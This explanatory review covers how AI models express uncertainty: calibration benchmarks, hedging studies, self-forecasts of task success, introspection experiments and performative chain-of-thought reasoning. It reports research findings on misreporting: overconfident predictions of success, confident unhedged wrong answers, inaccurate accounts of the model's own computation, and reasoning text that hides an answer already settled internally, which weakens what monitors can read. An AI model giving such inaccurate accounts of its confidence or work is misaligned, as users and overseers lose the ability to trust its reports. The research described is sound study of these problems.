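The Brier score has a different weakness. Accurate models can score well even if their stated confidence never varies. An assistant that is right 99% of the time and always says "99% sure" has a Brier score of about 0.01, but it doesn't tell users which answers to check. A fairer test is whether a model gets a lower score than it would by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the accuracy is *a*, that constant confidence has a Brier score of *a* × (1 − *a*), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the example with 70% accuracy.

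### Percentages from current models

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans had to train GPT-3 specially before its stated confidence was even moderately calibrated. Researchers now usually prompt the model for a percentage instead.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions involved spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always saying "25% sure". The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, despite being one of Google's newer models.

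A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost level with the best models. But the volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence on every question, their Brier scores would have been 0.208 and 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings lowered that score by about half, and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison shows how much of a good Brier score can come from accuracy alone.

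On the questions with unknowable answers, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of a blind guess among four options, although their guesses were right much more often. This kind of underconfidence exaggerates the models' limits, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that it is safer than overconfidence in most uses.

Results also vary a lot with the task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports three evaluations in which models stated their own confidence. AUROC, which measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.66 to 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one of the three, Gemini had the higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.67), so it would be the better choice for flagging answers to check. Claude was much better calibrated in that evaluation, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.159, which matters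 more to someone who needs believable percentages.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes results for newer models on a chart-reading quiz. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both right 97.1% of the time, but Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 97.8%. These averages show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident across the whole quiz. However, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each made only three errors in 102 answers, too few to show whether they were less confident in the answers they got wrong.

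Sánchez also gave the models the harder job of finding answers in a folder of synthetic financial documents full of irrelevant material. He concludes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. How a model's search ended was a better guide to its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it chose to stop searching, but only 44% when it reached its search limit and had to answer. For Fable 5 the figures were 87% and 72%. An audit found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how its automatic grader marked the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

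*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* evaluates two GPT-6 models using the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. GPT-6 Luna had an expected calibration error of 0.113, while GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning did better at 0.074. AUROC was 0.88 for Luna and 0.78 for Sol without reasoning, but both estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.91 for Sol. The analysis did not use the separate confidence value that Luna also returns, so the results may not apply to what Luna would tell a user who asked how sure it was.

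### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most users never ask an assistant to state its confidence as a percentage. They see whatever hedges it adds unprompted, and these may track its errors less closely than a percentage given on request.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied such hedges in five open-weight models. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms. A complete question might be "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The reduced form, with the name removed, would be "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so a model could get the reduced form right only by guessing who was meant or what the answer was.

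Two raters then sorted the answers by wording into three levels. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". "Assertive" answers contained words such as "definitely". Everything else was "qualified", including plain statements and answers with words such as "likely".

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore 24.7 ÷ 11.1 = 2.2 times as common on a wrong answer as on a right one, and this ratio tells a reader how far to revise their opinion of an answer:

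odds of error after seeing a hedge = odds of error before × 2.2.

Across both forms of the questions, about 44% of the answers were wrong, which is odds of 0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.79. Hedges were 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are about 1.75, a probability of 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or 64%. The absence of a hedge was 75.3 ÷ 88.9 = 0.85 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so the chance of error for an unhedged answer falls only to 40%.

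The AUROC was 0.56, close to chance, even though a hedge changes the chance of error by 20 percentage points, because AUROC covers all the answers and most of them had no hedge. For a sign that is either present or absent, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its rates in wrong and right answers, which here is 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues got a slightly different figure because they used all three levels of wording. If models had hedged 90% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, each hedge would have had about the same effect on the odds of error, but the AUROC would have been 0.75.

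About 440 of every 1,000 such answers would be wrong. A user who checked only the hedged answers would check about 170, find about 110 errors and miss the other 330.

Removing the name raised the share of attempted answers that were wrong from 39.1% to 52.0%. But models hedged their wrong answers at similar rates, 27.3% for the reduced questions and 22.3% for the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to the reduced questions first mentioned an assumption or the missing information.

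The models did better when they asked a question instead of answering. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the reduced questions, but on only 1.7% of the complete ones. Most of that 1.7% referred to a list of options the researchers had left out, so the models were right not to answer. Supplying the missing name eliminated nearly all the requests for clarification, as it should if they honestly signal missing information. But the models still answered about two-thirds of the reduced questions, when they should have asked or declined.

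The 75.3% figure depends on how hedging is defined and which models are tested. The raters at first agreed only weakly on what counted as a hedge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers once, they agreed completely. This shows that they could apply the rule consistently, but their initial disagreement suggests that ordinary readers might draw the line elsewhere. Someone who counts "likely" as a hedge would find fewer unhedged errors. The figure also varied between models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

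The test conditions may have discouraged hedging too. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model can shorten an answer by dropping its caveats. They also turned reasoning off or used the lowest setting available, which may have mattered. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard level, although high effort brought no further gain.

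Consumer chatbots also leave out caveats that their users need. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims online, both before and after it published articles about them. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which followed in October, is based on ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff scored the answers to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. The criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty, acknowledged its limitations and recognised when its information might be out of date.

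Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A percentage would not have fixed the answers about the UK, because an answer can be right for someone in England and wrong for someone in Scotland. "80% sure" would help neither of them much, while "this is the rule in England" would tell both whether it applies to them. If a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next while the facts stay the same, at least one version is wrong. Inconsistency like this is harder for users to notice, because someone who asks only once sees only one answer.

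### "This is hard for me" as a forecast

An assistant that says "this is hard for me" before a task is predicting that it is more likely to fail at this task than at others. One success doesn't refute the prediction, just as one dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain. But researchers can test the remark over many tasks by comparing the failure rate when the assistant makes it with the failure rate when it doesn't. They can also ask the assistant to estimate its chance of failure as a percentage, then calculate the Brier score and AUROC as they would for its confidence in an answer.

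A fair test needs the assistant to try every task, including those it called hard, because otherwise nobody would find out whether it could have done them. Its stated doubt must also be judged against its own record rather than a person's sense of difficulty, since the two can differ greatly.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, scored such forecasts on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in one attempt, warning it that failing later would be a very serious mistake, and separately tested whether it could solve the task. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at giving higher percentages to the tasks they could solve. A user could therefore still learn something from a low forecast. Newer and larger models were not generally better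 at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, although Claude models did improve with each step up in general ability.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine programming jobs and let it learn from its failures. Each job paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. A job with success probability *p* has an expected profit of 2*p* − 1 dollars, so it is worth taking only if *p* is above 50%. They chose the jobs so that each had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. A model that took every job would break even on average, and one that predicted its successes perfectly would average 50 cents per job offered.

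All the models remained overconfident, even though half of the attempts they could look back on had failed. Some made better decisions anyway. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about all jobs without getting better at telling which ones it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

This experiment also suggests that the percentages are more than words. Each model mostly accepted jobs above a certain stated chance of success and declined jobs below it, so its forecasts were a good guide to its decisions, even though they were wrong too often.

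### Doubt during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues found that most models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked through a task. The study used 499 software problems that required many steps and asked for a new estimate after each use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before responding forecast no better than the others, so the gain from extra reasoning in *ConfidenceBench* may not carry over to long tasks.

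Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model attempt 100 harder programming tasks and another copy estimate the chance of success before, during or after the work. The estimates are therefore judgements about a system with the same abilities, which differs slightly from an agent's report on its own work.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the actual rate |
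|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models' forecasts were much worse than a constant forecast equal to each model's actual success rate. Users would not know that rate in advance, but a company could measure it and show it to them, which would give them better forecasts than these models did.

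Reading the finished code didn't help the models spot failures. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models (0.64 versus 0.55 for Claude), though with only 100 tasks, each difference could be chance. One case suggests how finished work might mislead a reviewer. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, a model gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, not knowing the setting's exact internal name. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading the completed code, which looked plausible but failed.

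Doubt during the work was no better a guide. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, when the actual success rate was 27%. Its confidence fell on 97% of the tasks, by 46 points on those that ended in success and 38 points on those that ended in failure. A user who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped most would therefore have stopped a slightly larger share of the successes than of the failures. By the three-quarter point, Claude's AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. If a remark such as "this is proving harder than I expected" had been based on these estimates, it would have been of little use for predicting failure.

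Claude models became more confident as they worked in one study and less confident in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and instructions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to estimate its chance of success after each step, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model review the work so far and look for signs of confusion. The difference in instructions may have affected how much doubt the models expressed.

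Kaddour and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by asking reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered confidence in all three models and improved their calibration. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on failing code than on working code, which would make their doubt more informative, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 12 points on failing code and 11 points on working code, so the instruction made it sound less sure without making it better at identifying failures.

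## Whether the words report the model's own confidence

A model that gives a wrong answer without a hedge may have been sure of the answer, or unsure but written as if it were sure. Error rates can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers therefore compare the confidence a model's words convey with its intrinsic confidence, which is the model's own confidence in the answer, estimated from repeated samples, token probabilities or internal activations. Faithfulness is the agreement between the two.

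Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time it is asked, and writes "It's definitely Sydney." The statement is faithful because the words match the model's confidence, but the answer is wrong and the confidence is misplaced. If another model names Canberra every time but writes "Maybe it's Canberra," the statement is unfaithful because it understates the model's confidence, though few users would complain about a correct answer in a modest tone.

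The two models need different fixes. Training the first to write "maybe" would protect some users, but it would also make its words less faithful to its confidence unless that confidence fell too. The second needs only different wording. Its hedge leads users to check an answer the model never varies, and teaches them to ignore "maybe" when the model really is unsure. Low confidence didn't cause the hedge, so something else must have, perhaps politeness copied from human text or what the judges preferred in preference training.

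### Estimating confidence by asking again

The usual way to estimate intrinsic confidence is to ask the same question many times. Liu and Cohan do this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They take a model's answer, split it into sentences, and draw *K* further answers to the same question. A second model then checks whether each further answer contradicts each original sentence. The model's confidence in a sentence is

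1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *K*).

Suppose a model's original sentence dates a performance to 26 October 2021, and 5 of its 20 further answers give another date. Its confidence in the date is then 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If it had written "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", its words would have somewhat understated that confidence, because raters put the confidence this wording expresses at 45 to 65 out of 100.

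The formula counts a further answer that leaves out the date as agreement, because that answer contradicts nothing. An ambiguous question can lower the score even if the model has a firm answer to each reading, since some samples will be about one Springfield and some about another.

A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time, which gives the mistake a perfect consistency score. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A method that scores answers by how much the samples vary separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of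 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse, because right answers sometimes vary a little between samples and these errors don't.

This may not be a fault when measuring faithfulness, since the aim is to find out what the model is confident of, true or not. But the samples could also miss internal doubt that doesn't change what the model writes. Tan and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. So the activations held information about those errors that the samples did not show. This doesn't prove hidden doubt, because a probe can also learn which sorts of question tend to go wrong. A second model was a useful check, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the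 same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent one.

### Whether each hedge has a stable meaning

Researchers usually judge whether a hedge is faithful by asking how confident it sounds to people. A defender of the models could object that this is the wrong standard, because a model might use a word consistently but differently from people. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is near 0.9. Anyone who learned this could then tell how confident the model was, just as Rayco could have learned that "swordfish" meant high ability.

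Liu and Cohan tested this weaker standard on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in all the sentences that contained a given hedge. If a model wrote "I think" in 40 sentences and its confidence in them averaged 0.8, they took "I think" to mean a confidence of 0.8 for that model on that dataset. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker with its own average. Their prompt asked for hedges where the model was uncertain, so the results may not apply to hedges that models add unprompted.

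Within a task, each hedge went with a fairly stable level of confidence. The average confidence for a hedge on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When the average came from a different task, the typical error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, including from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. Some of the variation between tasks was related to difficulty. For several models, a hedge such as "probably" went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

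The hedges were also similar in meaning. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was only 8% to 29% of the mean, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the choice of hedge reflected little of that variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across tasks, but its hedges were also among the most similar. Its samples may agree with one another most of the time, which would make both figures small, so the small error may not reflect a stable vocabulary.

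Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence on every dataset and compared the rankings. Most models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68, where 1 means the same order every time, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

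A small example shows how one marker can do this. Suppose unhedged sentences have the highest confidence in two tasks, and four hedges rank below them in the order A, B, C, D in one task and C, A, D, B in the other. The rank correlation is 0.5 with all five markers, which looks like moderate agreement, but 0 without the unhedged sentences.

The objection therefore mostly fails. A reader can learn something from whether a model hedged at all, but little from whether it chose "perhaps" or "I believe". Telling the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty didn't help. Earlier work found that such a prompt brings hedges closer to what people take them to mean, but here it made the averages for different hedges even more similar.

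### What a percentage reports

A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but it may not measure the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Separately, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, ratings in words such as "almost certain" typically had an AUROC 0.13 higher for the choice than for correctness. For the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, the typical difference was only 0.02. Those probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for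 the ratings in words.

This pattern may have an innocent explanation. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below some threshold, the ratings will predict withdrawals very well even if they are honest but noisy estimates of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. "80% sure" would then mean something like "I would stand by this answer". That could be a faithful report of a real internal state, but a user who took it as an 80% chance of being correct would misread it.

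A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might store an estimate while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for a stored estimate in Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after the answer. The request for a rating comes later in the text, so nothing the model computes at that point can depend on it. The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question where the model had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps one token later had no such effect. The rating therefore drew on a state that existed before the request for it.

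However, that state is distinct from accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to read both accuracy and stated confidence from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. The two lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a shift along one would barely change the reading of the other. In two 3-billion-parameter models, *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) located a small group of components that raises stated confidence on wrong answers. Adjusting them in Qwen2.5 3B cut its expected calibration error on trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111. The model was so overconfident that lowering all its confidence ratings would have achieved much of this reduction, so the result doesn't show that the adjusted ratings were better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

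A model can also carry signs of an error that its self-assessment doesn't reflect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect when a calculation was running on corrupted input, but stated confidence depended only on whether the output looked plausible. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues against assuming that an agent's self-assessment can use whatever sensitivity the agent has to its own errors. It also cites a finding that models don't use their stated confidence to choose when to decline a question, even if wrong answers cost so much that declining would be the better policy. This is consistent with Kumaran's result if the ratings predict which answers a model will withdraw but the model doesn't withdraw more answers when the penalties increase.

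### Whether a model can report on its own state

Models learn from human text how people describe their thinking, and they can repeat such descriptions without checking that they are accurate. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as a school textbook would. An assistant that says "This is hard for me" could be repeating human text in the same way.

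Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria that a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness.

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
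- Internality: the state affects the description from inside the model, not through words the model has already written. A model that rereads its three failed attempts and concludes that it is struggling doesn't meet this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state before describing it. If researchers stimulate the concept of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have given in to an impulse to produce the word.

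Grounding is close to the requirement that a signal is honest only if the limit causes it. The last two criteria demand more than honesty does, since an assistant can honestly report a tool error without introspection. Introspection matters for limits that don't show up in the text, such as a weak memory of a date.

Lindsey tested for it by planting a concept in a model and asking whether the model noticed. He recorded the activations of several Claude models on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted their average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the word's concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have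 inferred the concept from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most effective settings. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, a general bias toward "yes". But most trials failed. In one of the odder failures, the model denied detecting the injected concept "ocean" but mentioned it anyway: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In successful trials, models often added details that the experiment could not verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

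Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a model apologizing for a mistake. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's response as if the model had written it, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. So whether the model admitted to a slip depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text of the conversation.

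Later work suggests that training holds these reports back. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B has features that push it to answer "No" by default when asked about an injected thought. Other features respond to the injection and suppress that default. Disabling the model's refusal mechanism raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Many of the original denials therefore reported a limit the model didn't have, since it could have detected the injection but had learned to answer "No".

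Preference training also helped create the ability. The same study tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The versions from before preference training claimed to detect thoughts whether or not there were any. The version trained by direct preference optimisation was the first that could tell the difference. Training on the preferred answers without the rejected ones did not produce the ability.

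Because these experiments relied on another model to grade free-form replies, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task with one right answer. They altered the activations at one of ten marked places in a text, or at none, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Three small open models found the right place 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result. When nothing had been altered, two of the models answered "none" almost 90% of the time, but the third named a place in over a third of trials. Restoring one group of components to its undisturbed state suppressed the model's report of a change, even when other components still carried information about the location.

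These results don't show that a model can detect its own uncertainty. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model could detect that something is unusual without being able to distinguish a firm memory from a weak one.

Asking may also change the state that the answer is supposed to describe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where a rating was related to its probe, the probe reading from before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the reading from after the question explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probed states as much as a question about feelings did. Stored confidence in Gemma persisted until someone asked for it,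 so the problem may not affect every kind of report. But it is a reason to be wary when an assistant answers "How are you finding this?" with an account of its frustration.

### Whether the model does better than an outside observer

An accurate self-report may not require special access to one's own state. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine a person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

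Researchers tested an earlier claim that models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than other models were, and neither did better than chance.

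The same comparison is possible for confidence. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Neither model predicted its own errors better than the other model did.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in comparisons like this. The three models studied agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning that both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. An observer that can predict which questions it would get right will therefore usually predict the other model's results too, even if it knows nothing about that model. To address this, the researchers trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions in this test, a probe using the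 model's own activations beat one using another model's by about 5%. On mathematical questions it had no advantage.

A self-report can fail this test and still be an honest signal, because a hedge that tracks the assistant's real limits is useful to users even if another model could have given the same warning. But failing the test removes any reason to trust the assistant's account of itself over an outsider's. A developer could use a second model to flag doubtful answers, and that model would benefit less from sounding modest.

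Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer a way to check grounding without relying on what the model says. They trained models to choose products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences. Early in training, one model chose well, but the correlation between its descriptions and its choices was only 0.25. The correlation later reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences. The researchers then compared which internal components mattered for choosing and for describing. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't, on a scale where 1 would mean identical patterns. Researchers could in principle look for the same overlap between the components that produce a weak answer and those that produce the hedge,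 but so far the method has worked only in this narrow setting.

### How "I can't answer" switches off

Anthropic traced one common admission, that the model has too little information to answer, to a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default. Features that respond to familiar people and things switch the circuit off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates those features, so the model answers a question about his sport. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

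*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar features in other models. Adjusting them could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent facts about people it didn't.

This "I don't know" has a real internal cause, and it is informative because models usually know more about names they recognise. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions fits this account, since the names a model recognises depend on its own training. But the circuit responds to familiarity, and a model may recognise a scientist's name from many lists of authors without having learned what the scientist discovered. The name can then switch off the default "I don't know", and the model invents a plausible discovery. A user can be somewhat reassured when the model admits ignorance about an obscure person, but has more reason to be careful when it answers readily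 about someone whose name is widely known but whose work is not.

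## Displayed struggle in reasoning and in replies

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" are common there. Struggle can also appear in the reply itself, as when Gemma wrote "I am clearly failing". Both look like admissions of difficulty, but they need separate treatment because hesitation in reasoning is somewhat connected to a model's internal uncertainty, while the intensity of distress in replies depends mostly on the model's training and the user's behavior.

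### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied how early a model's final answer exists inside it, compared with when the answer shows in its reasoning. They used two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in each piece of reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

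- A probe read the model's internal activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it favoured, or declined if the text favoured none.

If the first two methods succeed much earlier than the third, the model already leans strongly towards an answer that a reader can't yet see. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the model's internal state, and doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead.

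On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers measured this difference by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A gap near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it.

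| Model and questions | Gap between probe and text monitor | Gap between forced answer and text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was therefore largely performative on easy questions but hardly performative on hard ones. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions was about half its gap on easy ones.

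One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before R1 had written a word, the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to the answer R1 eventually gave. R1 still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. A reader would have thought R1 was searching its memory.

Two features of the experiment may have widened the gaps. The prompt told the models to analyse each question step by step, so some of the unnecessary text may have come from following that instruction. The researchers also told the text monitor to decline rather than guess too early, which delayed its predictions. But both instructions applied to easy and hard questions alike, so they can't easily explain why R1's gap was so much larger on the easy ones.

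To check whether the later text affected the answer, the researchers also stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer instead. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy and cut 68% of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and cut half the text. So even on hard questions, where the reasoning was mostly genuine, a good deal of it did little to improve accuracy.

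Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. The probe could detect the answer earliest in the full-sized R1. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The same paragraph of deliberation could therefore help a small model reach its answer but be unnecessary for a large model that has already settled on one.

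Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found less difference between easy and hard tasks. They tested nine open models, most of them much smaller than R1, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated whether the model had internally settled on the right answer and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after its internal answer had stopped changing. This was the most common kind of mismatch on both easy and hard tasks. Replacing these steps with other text changed the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points.

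The two studies disagree less than they appear to. On GPQA-Diamond, the only question set they share, Li and colleagues found that text and internal answer matched on 70% to 81% of steps, which is above their average. Their method also tracks only the right answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one looks undecided. Models settle on wrong answers more often on hard questions, so the method could miss some performative reasoning there.

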